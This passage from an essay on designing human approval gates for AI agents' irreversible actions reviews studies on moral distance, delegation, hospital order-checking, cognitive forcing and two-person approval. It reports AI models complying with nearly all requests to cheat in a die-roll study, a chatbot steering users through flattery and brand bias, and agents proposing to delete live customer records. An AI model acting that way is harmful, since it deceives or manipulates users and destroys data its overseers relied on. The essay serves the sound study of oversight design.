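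Overall, 31.6% preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million, a drop of only four percentage points for twenty times as many deaths. People did respond more to the difference when many soldiers were at risk. With 40,000 American lives at stake, 50% supported the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 35.9% supported the one that would kill 2 million. But when the war would kill 1,000 soldiers or fewer, the number of civilian deaths made little difference.

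People may disagree about whether either strike could be justified, but the larger one is plainly harder to justify for the same military benefit. Many people barely used the relevant number, even though it was in front of them. The result therefore gives some evidence about how well people distinguish more justifiable actions from less justifiable ones, which Milgram's experiment could not.

Slovic and colleagues then showed everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6% to 5.1%. The comparison made them give weight to the extra deaths, but it also raised their support for using a nuclear weapon at all from 27.6% to 40.0%, because many who had preferred the ground war now chose the smaller strike as the lesser evil.

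Being asked twice does not explain the rise, because total support for bombing hardly changed (31.6% to 32.2%) among people who saw the smaller strike first and then the larger one. An approval prompt could cause a similar rise in support. If an agent offers to delete either all of a customer's records or only last year's, the smaller deletion may look moderate when the right answer is to delete nothing.

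Descriptions of suffering seem to work more straightforwardly. In a survey experiment published in 2021, Koch and Wells told some Americans how nuclear and conventional strikes would affect a city's buildings and surroundings, and told others how the strikes would affect its people. Both kinds of information made respondents significantly less likely to support using nuclear weapons, according to Political Violence at Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*. Those who read about human suffering also felt more sympathy for the civilians. Koch and Wells described the effects of both types of weapon, so the nuclear strike was not the only option with disturbing details.

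The same survey gives a reason to doubt that sympathy would persist under authority. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022) reports that respondents were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the president had decided on it. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers, and national security officials were more reluctant than the public in similar surveys, so these percentages don't predict what a real decision-maker would do.

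Making harm vivid can push people towards an irreversible action as well as away from it. In the study by Slovic and colleagues, support for the strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save. Women supported it more than men did when the article gave a number of American deaths, and less when it gave none. The researchers attribute this to a wish to protect the troops. About 65% of those who supported a strike regarded their choice as virtuous, compared with 70% of those who preferred to continue the ground war. So approvers may feel the moral weight of a decision strongly and conclude that they have a duty to say yes.

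### Delegation and responsibility

Someone who approves an AI agent's action is distant from the victim and also from the act, because the agent carries it out. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how this distance affects honesty. Participants reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying.

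Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and chose how to instruct it. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Another picked a set of example reports for the machine to learn from. A third turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Honest participants (approximate) |
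|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as cheats. Writing "report 6" makes them face what they are doing, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the dishonest details to the machine.

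The ways of giving instructions also differed in how easy it was to be slightly dishonest. The dial had five settings between its two ends, and some people may have seen a small move towards profit as a reasonable compromise, which could explain part of the drop to 15%. The stakes were also only a few cents. Even so, the large gap between writing rules and setting a goal is another reason to show approvers the exact rows an agent will delete, since that makes it harder for them to avoid thinking about the deletion.

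Whether the delegate was a person or a machine mattered less. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. But many human delegates refused to cheat fully when asked, even though obeying would have earned them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Those models are old now, and explicit prohibitions made them comply less often. Still, when an agent does comply, the approver loses the safeguard a reluctant subordinate would have provided.

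People gave the instructions in those experiments, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied people in a position closer to an approver's. Their 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six responses or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the responses it classified as unsafe, leaving different participants with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every response led to a crash.

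Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. An ordinary approval prompt, with one proposed action and a choice of yes or no, resembles the one-option version. Participants with one option could also refuse, but people in all the groups rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, perhaps because doing nothing would not save the drone. Refusing an agent's request to delete a table is a real alternative, so the approver may feel more responsible than a participant with one option did.

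The people who felt least responsible also made the best decisions over the first nine situations. The design partly explains this, because in those situations the AI always left the correct response available, so anyone with a single option only had to accept it. But the result still shows that people can feel less responsible and decide better. If the agent is nearly always right, giving approvers a wider choice may make them feel more responsible and decide worse.

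### The dispute over dispassionate killing

Military ethicists disagree about whether emotion restrains people at all. Their debate is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, but much of it concerns the people who authorise killing.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) argues that the worst violence is often dispassionate. It draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. When an authority approves violence, the people who carry it out stop treating the decision as their own. Routine breaks the work into small tasks, leaving fewer moments when anyone would ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation removes the victims from moral concern. Renic and Schwarz see all three in the American drone programme and quote Barack Obama's complaint that its machinery "started becoming too easy".

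Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. He argues that hardly anyone reflects on the value of life in a firefight, because most soldiers are trying to survive, and that fear and anger do more damage than compassion prevents. He adds that most modern killing already happens at a distance, where little prompts compassion. Compassion also can't prevent accidents, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

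He also questions whether mercy is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in plain view, and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that their case does not depend on people being good. They argue that only a human can understand what killing means, so a machine should not take over that judgment. They accept that keeping a person in the process is not enough, because a person approving targets proposed by an AI system can end up accepting them in rapid succession.

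Heller has the better evidence on whether emotion reliably restrains people in combat. Someone can also feel responsible and still miss an error. An operator who mistakes a civilian for a fighter may feel the full weight of killing and still fire.

Renic and Schwarz's argument is stronger when the system's categories are flawed. They write that American forces in Vietnam measured success by counting enemy dead and defined "enemy" very loosely. A person has to see the individual to notice that the label doesn't fit. Fisher's argument requires that the abstraction hide something relevant, and here it does. But Renic and Schwarz chose episodes in which restraint had already failed, so their historical cases cannot show how often feeling would have made the difference.

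### Harm to approvers and the risk of selecting callous ones

A person who feels responsible for a death may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Renic and Schwarz open their article with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, felt immense guilt about it and became a psychiatric patient. Some supporters of autonomous weapons see relief from this burden as one of the weapons' advantages.

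The distance that makes killing easier also seems to protect the people who do it. Heller cites many studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. The comparison with pilots who fly in the aircraft is less clear. One study he cites found that these pilots had fewer psychiatric symptoms than drone operators, and another found no relevant difference. Post-traumatic stress is also different from moral injury, and soldiers in close combat face dangers that drone operators do not. But if distance does protect people, a gate that makes the victims feel closer removes some of that protection, even for approvers who made the right decision.

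Most approvals of AI actions are far less grave than approving a killing. The concern is greatest where an action, such as refusing someone treatment, can do serious harm and the same few people approve such actions every day. An organisation that deliberately makes these approvals painful is asking its staff to suffer for the sake of others, so it should have good reason to think the pain prevents harm.

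Approvers also differ in how much pain they feel. In the earlier formula, the personal cost k will be large for a conscientious approver and close to zero for someone who doesn't care, so moral friction may slow down the people who were already careful and have no effect on the rest. Slovic and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they scored participants on eight attitudes they took as signs of punitiveness, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive participants were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to support a nuclear strike. More than 40% of the most punitive group would have killed 100,000 or even 2 million civilians to save 100 soldiers.

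Over time, an unpleasant gate could also change who does the approving. People who find the work distressing may leave or avoid it, and colleagues in a hurry will learn who approves readily. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing an ant. In the ladybug experiment, the students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). They may have cared less from the start, in which case the organisation needs to choose its approvers carefully, or the killing may have dulled their feelings, in which case it needs to limit how many such decisions each person makes.

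### Milder versions for AI approvals

A software company could pursue Fisher's aim without the violence by showing the approver whom the action will affect, naming the person responsible for the decision, or asking the approver to state the consequence aloud. None of the experiments above tested any of these measures on people approving an AI agent's actions. The drone study by Faas and colleagues comes nearest, but it varied only the number of options. Slovic and colleagues recommend simulations and stories that make nuclear harm vivid, but they have not tested them. The case for the milder measures is therefore an inference from other settings.

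Showing who is affected has the best chance of helping approvers tell harmful requests from harmless ones, if the display changes with the request. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a car rental firm's bookings. The prompt could show that 412 customers have cars reserved this week and list a few of their bookings. If the bookings were only test data, the prompt would show no customers, and the approver could approve the deletion without worry. A warning that "people may be harmed" would look the same in both cases, so it could only make the approver more reluctant in general or lead them to ignore it.

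The software should take these details from the database itself, since an agent that has mistaken live data for test data will describe it wrongly. It should also show what happens if the approver refuses. Concern for soldiers' lives moved Slovic's participants towards a nuclear strike, and a prompt that shows only the people harmed by acting, or only those harmed by waiting, will bias approvers. Because of psychic numbing, a total such as 412 may mean little on its own, but a few individual bookings give no sense of scale, so an approver probably needs to see both.

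Refusal should be as easy to see as approval. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports a survey experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner, in which more people declined to launch a nuclear weapon when "don't launch" was on the list of options. When it was not listed, participants who wanted that option apparently did not think to ask for it. Listing refusal as an option adds no work for the approver, and it matters most when an agent presents several versions of an action.

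A prompt can easily name the responsible person, for instance with "You, Dana Ortiz, are authorising this deletion." In Milgram's experiment, nearly everyone went along when another person gave the shocks, which suggests that people restrain themselves less when they can see the act as someone else's. But naming approvers does not give them the knowledge or power to decide well, and Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer without a meaningful choice can end up as a scapegoat. Approvers who expect blame may also refuse sound requests to protect themselves, because people usually notice a disaster sooner than a useful action that never happened.

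Having the approver state the consequence comes closest to what Fisher wanted from the president's words to George. An approver might have to say, "I am deleting 412 customers' bookings, and we cannot get them back." The experiments by Köbis and colleagues offer some indirect support, since people cheated less when they had to spell out the false report than when they could set a vague goal. But those participants wrote their own instructions, and an approver who reads out a sentence the software wrote may not think about it at all. By the fiftieth deletion of the week, the approver could be saying the sentence as automatically as they once pressed the key, so a company that tries this should probably keep it for rare actions.

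## Making the approver do more work before saying yes

Some tasks are harder to do without thinking than reading a prepared sentence aloud. A gate could require the approver to press a confirm button, retype the name of whatever the action will change, write a reason for approving, or work out the right action before seeing the agent's proposal.

Each of these takes more effort than the last. But as with moral friction, a task helps the approver tell harmful requests from sound ones only if the approver has to take in something that differs between them. Suppose again that an agent mistakes a car rental firm's live bookings for test data and proposes to delete them.

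| Task | What the approver must process | How it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|
| Press a confirm button | That a request is waiting | They click as soon as the box appears |
| Retype an identifier | Which database the action will change | They copy the name from the prompt |
| Write a reason | Why these bookings should go | They reuse a stock phrase such as "cleanup" |
| Judge before seeing the proposal | Which records ought to go | They enter any answer to reach the proposal |

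### One click and retyping in hospitals

Hospitals have tested the two lightest tasks on real decisions. Clinicians who order drugs and tests on a computer sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. The order itself may be sensible, just as an agent may propose a reasonable deletion but aim it at the wrong database.

Staff rarely report wrong-patient orders, so Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched hospital records for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. The rate was 58 per 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary by Adelman's research group. Interruptions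 seem to be the main cause. Adelman and colleagues traced more than 80% of the errors to them, according to Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023) in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. A second saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. A third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

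The single click cut the odds that an order would be cancelled and reordered by 16%, and retyping cut them by 40%. At the 2009 rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, that would mean about 49 with the click and 35 with retyping. The trial was large enough to separate the two effects fairly clearly, since the plausible range was 2% to 28% for the click and 29% to 50% for retyping.

Retyping probably works because it makes clinicians compare the patient they have in mind with the record on the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports that one emergency department added a similar step and saw 35% fewer near misses over eight weeks. According to Garrod and colleagues, some of those clinicians said they had noticed they were in the wrong record before the software flagged it. A clinician ordering for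 the right patient can type the details and carry on, so there is no obvious reason the step would block sound orders. It seems to help clinicians tell wrong orders from right ones without making them more reluctant to approve orders in general.

Part of the benefit may come from the pause alone. Lombardi and colleagues cite a study by Green and colleagues in which clinicians could not close a confirmation box for 2.5 seconds, and wrong-patient orders fell by 30% in the short term. Different hospitals ran these studies with different methods, so the percentages do not show how much of retyping's effect comes from the typing itself.

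The counting method also misses errors that the clinician didn't notice. If retyping made clinicians more confident and less likely to recheck an order afterwards, the count would fall even if they made just as many errors. There is no sign that this happened, but the count would not show it if it had.

Approvers of AI actions are usually in a weaker position than these clinicians. A doctor chose the patient and knows who it should be, but the agent chose the table, so an approver who never had a particular table in mind has nothing to compare with the name on the screen. Replit's requirement to type "restore" is the same for every backup, so it confirms that the person wants to restore something but not that they picked the right copy. Typing the database's name is better, but if the prompt displays the name, a hurried approver will copy it even if it's wrong. A gate would test more if it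 asked for something the approver knows from elsewhere, such as which customer the work is for, and didn't display the answer.

### Photographs and clearer names

Hospitals have also reduced these errors without giving clinicians anything extra to do. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) studied about 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Clinicians cancelled and reordered 133 of every 100,000 orders when the record showed the patient's photograph, compared with 186 when it did not. After adjustment for differences between patients, staff and workload, the odds were 43% lower with a photograph.

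The study did not randomise which patients had photographs. Clinicians made fewer of these errors with the sickest patients, who were also less likely to have a photograph, so the comparison probably understated the benefit. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of these errors for patients with photographs in a children's hospital system, also without randomisation.

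Adelman later led a trial that compared a photograph with a photograph plus a click. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see a photograph in a banner at the top of the record, in a pop-up alert, in both or in neither, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2018). Clinicians had to click the pop-up but did not have to respond to the banner. All three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly. Adding the pop-up to the banner reduced errors only slightly further, which could have been chance, and Adelman judged it not worth the extra alert fatigue.

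Distinctive names can also help prevent errors. Hospitals used to register newborns under names like "Babygirl Jackson" or "Babygirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that when one intensive care unit switched to names built on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

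Retyping, by contrast, took 6.2 seconds per ordering session in the study by Lombardi and colleagues, who give 6.6 seconds for Adelman's trial. In the Boston department, clinicians without photographs cancelled and reordered in 474 of every 100,000 sessions. If retyping took 6.6 seconds per session and prevented 40% of these events, staff would spend about an hour typing for each one prevented. Clinicians had caught all of these errors themselves within minutes, but retyping would presumably also prevent some errors that nobody would have caught.

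These results are a reason to try improving the approval screen before giving the approver an extra task. Company databases often have names as alike as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson", so a gate could mark live data with a distinctive banner. The benefit may be smaller than in hospitals, because databases don't have faces, which people recognise with very little effort.

### Writing a reason

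A written reason requires the approver to connect the proposal with their goal. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept*, a study of students in a data science course at an American university. Each student drafted a short data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had planted flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference, and a structure that did not suit a proposal.

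One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. Another 64 did the same but had to write a brief reason each time. The last column below shows discrimination, calculated by applying the earlier formula to the group averages and counting the flawed suggestions as harmful requests.

| Group | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
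|---|---|---|---|
| Click only | 65% | 81% | 0.5 |
| Click and written reason | 41% | 86% | 1.3 |

Students who had to give reasons became better at telling sound suggestions from unsound ones. They accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, though that rise could be chance. If they had simply become more reluctant to approve anything, they would have accepted fewer sound suggestions, and there is no sign of that.

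Requiring more clicks did not have this effect. A further 62 students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did so. Among those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to help, and developers who split an agent's work into many small approvals assume the same.

Many of the written reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some pasted "Not really necessary" under every flawed suggestion they rejected. Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it did not fit their argument, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that did.

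It is therefore unclear why writing reasons helped. The extra time it took may have been enough. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although suspicion alone should have led them to reject more of the sound ones too. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so these students, like Yan's participants, had more reason to pay attention than an approver normally would.

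The extra time would add up when there are many requests to approve. Among students who did not accept everything, the typical time for all eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to about 297, or about 22 seconds more per decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with 10 harmful ones, approvers would spend about six extra hours to stop two or three more harmful requests, and only if the effect held when harmful requests were rare.

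A different experiment found no clear benefit from making people write a response to a warning. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without any protection, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other rates.

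The study split 150 participants across five groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from writing. Its participants also had a different task from Tao's students, who had to defend a decision rather than answer a warning that interrupted their conversation. The result is still evidence against assuming that requiring a typed reply improves a good warning.

The usefulness of written reasons also depends on what the approver already knows. Tao and colleagues worry that this kind of friction mostly helps people who could already spot flaws.

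### Forming a judgment before seeing the proposal

The most demanding task, called cognitive forcing, makes approvers reason for themselves before they can accept the machine's answer. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) give as examples checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules requiring a doctor to name another possible diagnosis before settling on one.

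Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the study that most later work builds on. Their designs included delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only on request. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that people who have to think first rely less on wrong advice but often find the system harder to use. Approvers who see the machine's answer first may only look for reasons to agree with it. Reaching their own answer beforehand gives them something to compare it with.

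Cognitive forcing does not always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric judgments of violence risk, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forcing is least effective for the people most likely to accept a proposal without thinking. The subject may also have mattered, because violence is hard to predict and people who are unsure of their first judgment have little reason to keep it when the AI's recommendation differs.

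Ghosh and colleagues studied a case closer to AI agents, in which people review a plan before accepting the work based on it. Their 214 participants completed writing tasks with an AI system that produced both a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

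Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked. Asking both kinds of question had no clear advantage and may have done harm. If an agent plans to "clean up" a database by deleting a table, a question about assumptions might lead the approver to ask how the agent knows that nobody uses the table. However, approvers who rely less on the agent are not necessarily better at telling good actions from bad ones.

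Any design that makes people think first also makes them wait, so a fair test has to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. Su and colleagues tried to do this with 398 people who wrote an essay about the four-day working week. One group could have a chatbot write text for them from the start. A second group could only get coaching until their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument, which unlocked the text-writing feature. A third group also began with coaching, but the feature was due to unlock after the same delay as for a matched member of the second group, regardless of what they had written. The rest wrote without AI. Everyone then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages on the same subject, four of which were flawed.

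The people who had to earn access judged the passages faster, in 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.3 for those who only faced a delay and 22.2 for those with immediate access. They were not reliably more accurate, as accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. The group that had to earn access found and correctly diagnosed 44% of the flawed passages, the delay group 45%, and the immediate-access group 38%, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

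The comparison with delay has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the delay group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to earn access or wait. Of the 94 people in the delay group, 34 never got the text-writing feature before submitting their essays, 14 of them because of a faulty timer. The passages also came after the essay, so the experiment measured how well people later judged related material, not whether they approved a proposal in front of them. The results suggest that earlier thinking can make later checking quicker, but give no good evidence that it helps people catch more errors than waiting does.

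An approval gate could use unlocking by asking the approver which records should be deleted before showing which ones the agent selected. The software could then highlight the differences. An approver who wrote "test accounts only" would see that the agent had chosen 412 customers with cars reserved. The drawback is that the approver has to do some of the work they had delegated, and may be unable to if the task is complex.

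### Habituation and workarounds

People respond less to something the more often they see it, which is called habituation. Researchers have studied this in computer security warnings for years, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise several results that apply to approval prompts. Repeated warnings lose their effect, though changing how they look slows the decline. Brain imaging suggests that people disregard warnings partly because they are busy with something else when the warnings appear, and they disregard far fewer at less demanding moments. In one study, designs that briefly blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

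A coding tool could follow this advice by holding an approval request until the programmer stops typing and by making a rare deletion look different from a routine file edit. Neither change would help if the approval prompt does not show what a command will do.

Heavier tasks can also lose their effect as people get used to them. In Lombardi's emergency department, clinicians who knew the system well retyped the patient's details in 4.0 seconds, compared with an average of 6.2. They may have become better typists, or they may have stopped comparing the details with the patient. Adelman's trial ran for about seven months and Lombardi's project for eight weeks, so neither shows whether the benefit lasts for years. Garrod and colleagues also describe "clicking fatigue" among clinicians whose ordering systems had too many steps.

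People find ways around steps that get in the way of their job. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why American safety guidance no longer tells hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. The rule was meant to address clinicians switching between records and ordering in the wrong one, but a randomised trial and several other studies found that it did not reduce wrong-patient errors. It slowed work without making anyone check who the patient was. Clinicians reported getting around it by using colleagues' logins and giving orders aloud, which created new risks.

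Barcode checks have a similar weakness. Staff are supposed to scan the patient's wristband at the bedside, but the software also accepts a copy scanned somewhere else.

Written tasks are also easy to evade. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes a chatbot that would not answer prompts of fewer than 20 words. During development, Chen and Gero found that a length rule alone was easy to get round, so they added a check for repeated text. An approver could also have a chatbot write the reason. Su and colleagues discouraged this by blocking copying between their essay editor and other windows, but few workplaces could do the same.

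### Which tasks improved discrimination

Retyping has the strongest evidence from real work, but the typed details have to identify the target. Written reasons have the clearest evidence of helping people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, because Tao and colleagues counted both kinds, though only in one classroom exercise. In Adelman's trial, a confirm button helped slightly when it displayed the patient's details. Separate clicks had no measurable effect on Tao's students, and the limit on open records only added effort. Making people form their own judgment first has worked in some settings and failed in others, and Su's experiment doesn't settle whether it catches more errors than an equal delay.

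The results are probably mixed because checking takes more effort in some cases than in others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on bad AI advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. Chen and Gero tested six kinds of friction on 24 people and reached a compatible view. All six increased workload, but they kept people involved only when the effort went into the content. One made users hold down four keys at once to see the chatbot's answer, which does not help them judge whether the answer is right.

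For an irreversible AI action, the extra task should therefore match the most likely mistake. If the main danger is acting on the wrong target, the system could ask the approver to type an identifier that the prompt doesn't show. If the main danger is a bad decision about the right target, a specific question that needs a short written answer, such as "How do you know nobody uses these records?", is more promising than a box marked "reason". Both tasks suit actions that are rare enough that the approver won't respond out of habit, and neither has yet been tested with people approving an agent's actions.

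## Requiring more than one person to approve

Requiring more than one person to approve an action adds another person's judgment, while retyping and written reasons are meant to improve a single approver's. Banks use multi-person approval for vaults and large transfers, and Amazon's cloud service lets customers require it before anyone opens a store of backups. It can also stop a single approver who wants to do harm, which giving that approver extra tasks could not do.

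### The Minuteman launch procedure

A well-known two-person rule governs the crews who control American Minuteman nuclear missiles. A launch goes through these steps:

1. An order arrives with an authorisation code.
2. Two officers open a safe that holds a sealed envelope with a verification code inside. The safe has two locks, and each officer can open only one of them.
3. Both officers compare the codes and must agree that the order is valid.
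4. Each officer puts a launch key into a slot, and they turn their keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
5. The crew of another control centre verifies the code and turns its own two keys.

Requiring two people makes it very hard for one officer to launch a missile by accident or out of malice. Air Force policy on critical weapons also requires each of them to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. But the officers check only whether the order is authentic, and if the codes match, they have to launch. The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, which is why Roger Fisher aimed his proposal at the president and not at the crews.

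Major Harold Hering ran into this gap in late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president. During missile training, he asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The Air Force pulled him from training and later moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". When he appealed, the Air Force argued that an officer in his position had no need to know whether a launch order was lawful. The board of inquiry ruled against him, and he was out of the service in 1975. A general later recalled that Hering had set conditions on his willingness to launch. Hering denied this and said he had only wanted to know what checks existed on the president.

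The Air Force took this position because officers in a control centre know little about the wider situation, and an enemy may not fear retaliation if each crew can decide for itself whether to retaliate. But this means only one person has judged whether to launch, although four people turn keys.

A company can easily build the same gap into an approval gate. Suppose a manager tells an agent to erase a customer's records, and two engineers have to confirm the request. If they check only that it came from the manager and names the right database, they have only authenticated the order. To judge the decision, they need to know why the manager wants the records erased and need permission to refuse.

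### How much a second approver can catch

Let q be the probability that an approver lets a harmful request through. If an action needs two approvers and they decide independently, the probability that a harmful request goes ahead is q². Anthropic's testers had a q of 0.864 for dangerous commands. Two independent approvers like them would both approve about 75% of such commands, because each would catch only 13.6% of the commands they saw.

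People's mistakes are rarely independent, because a request that fools one person is more likely to fool another. A correlation, r, measures this on a scale where 0 means that the decisions are unrelated and 1 means that the two people always decide alike. The probability that both approve is then

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the variance of a single yes-or-no decision. Multiplying it by r gives the amount by which the probability of joint approval exceeds what it would be if the two approvers decided independently. When r is 1, the expression reduces to q, and the second approver makes no difference.

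The table applies the formula to Anthropic's testers and to the people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action. Its last column covers a different rule, in which three people see the request and any two can approve it. Amazon's service allows such rules.

| Share of harmful requests approved | One approver | Both of two, independent | Both of two, r = 0.5 | Any two of three, independent |
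|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers (q = 0.864) | 86.4% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Yan's participants (q = 0.403) | 40.3% | 16.2% | 28.3% | 35.6% |

A second approver helps much more when both people read the request. When approvers are careless, a two-of-three rule is worse than having one approver, because any two careless people out of the three can approve a harmful request. Organisations adopt such rules so that work can continue when someone is away, but with approvers like the testers, the third approver would do more harm than good.

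Requiring a second approval also blocks more sound requests. If each approver accepts 97% of them, two independent approvers both accept about 94%. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests with 10 harmful ones, a second approver like Anthropic's testers would stop about one more harmful request and block about 29 more sound ones. Discrimination improves slightly because two people have looked at the request, with d′ rising from about 0.8 to 0.9. With approvers like Yan's, d′ rises from about 1.8 to 2.2. The rule also raises the approval threshold, since a single objection blocks a request.

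The r of 0.5 is an assumption, but Yan's figures give a lower bound on the real value in her set-up. The people who decided on every request were far more willing to let the assistant phone the airport than to approve its other overreaching requests. That difference alone implies a correlation of about 0.16 between the decisions of two people who never spoke to each other.

Adding approvers helps less when they tend to miss the same harmful requests. Suppose half of all harmful requests are obvious, and each approver catches 80% of those, while the other half are disguised well enough that nobody catches them. One approver lets through 60% of harmful requests. Two would let through 36% if their misses were independent, but here they let through 52%, and a third lowers that only to about 50%.

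A different kind of checker can help more than another person. In Anthropic's August experiment, the testers and auto mode, the automated classifier, both approved the same 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. About 100 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated, so the correlation between their mistakes was roughly 0.09. Together they let through about 10% of the commands, compared with 75% for two independent testers, but nearly all of that improvement came from the classifier being better at spotting these commands.

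All these figures assume that people review as carefully in pairs as they do alone. But people tend to feel less responsible when others share a task, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The first approver may count on the second to find any problem, and the second may take the first approval as a sign that there isn't one. Either habit raises q. For approvers like Anthropic's testers, a small rise would cancel the benefit of a second person, since two people who each caught 7% of dangerous commands would together catch no more than one who caught 13.6% alone. For Yan's participants, the drop would have to be larger, from catching about 60% of overreach to catching 36%.

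### Double-checking by nurses

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is based on direct observation of 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The hospital required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. In an independent check, the second nurse reached a conclusion without help. In a "primed" check, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by announcing the dose she had worked out.

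| Check on doses that required one | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

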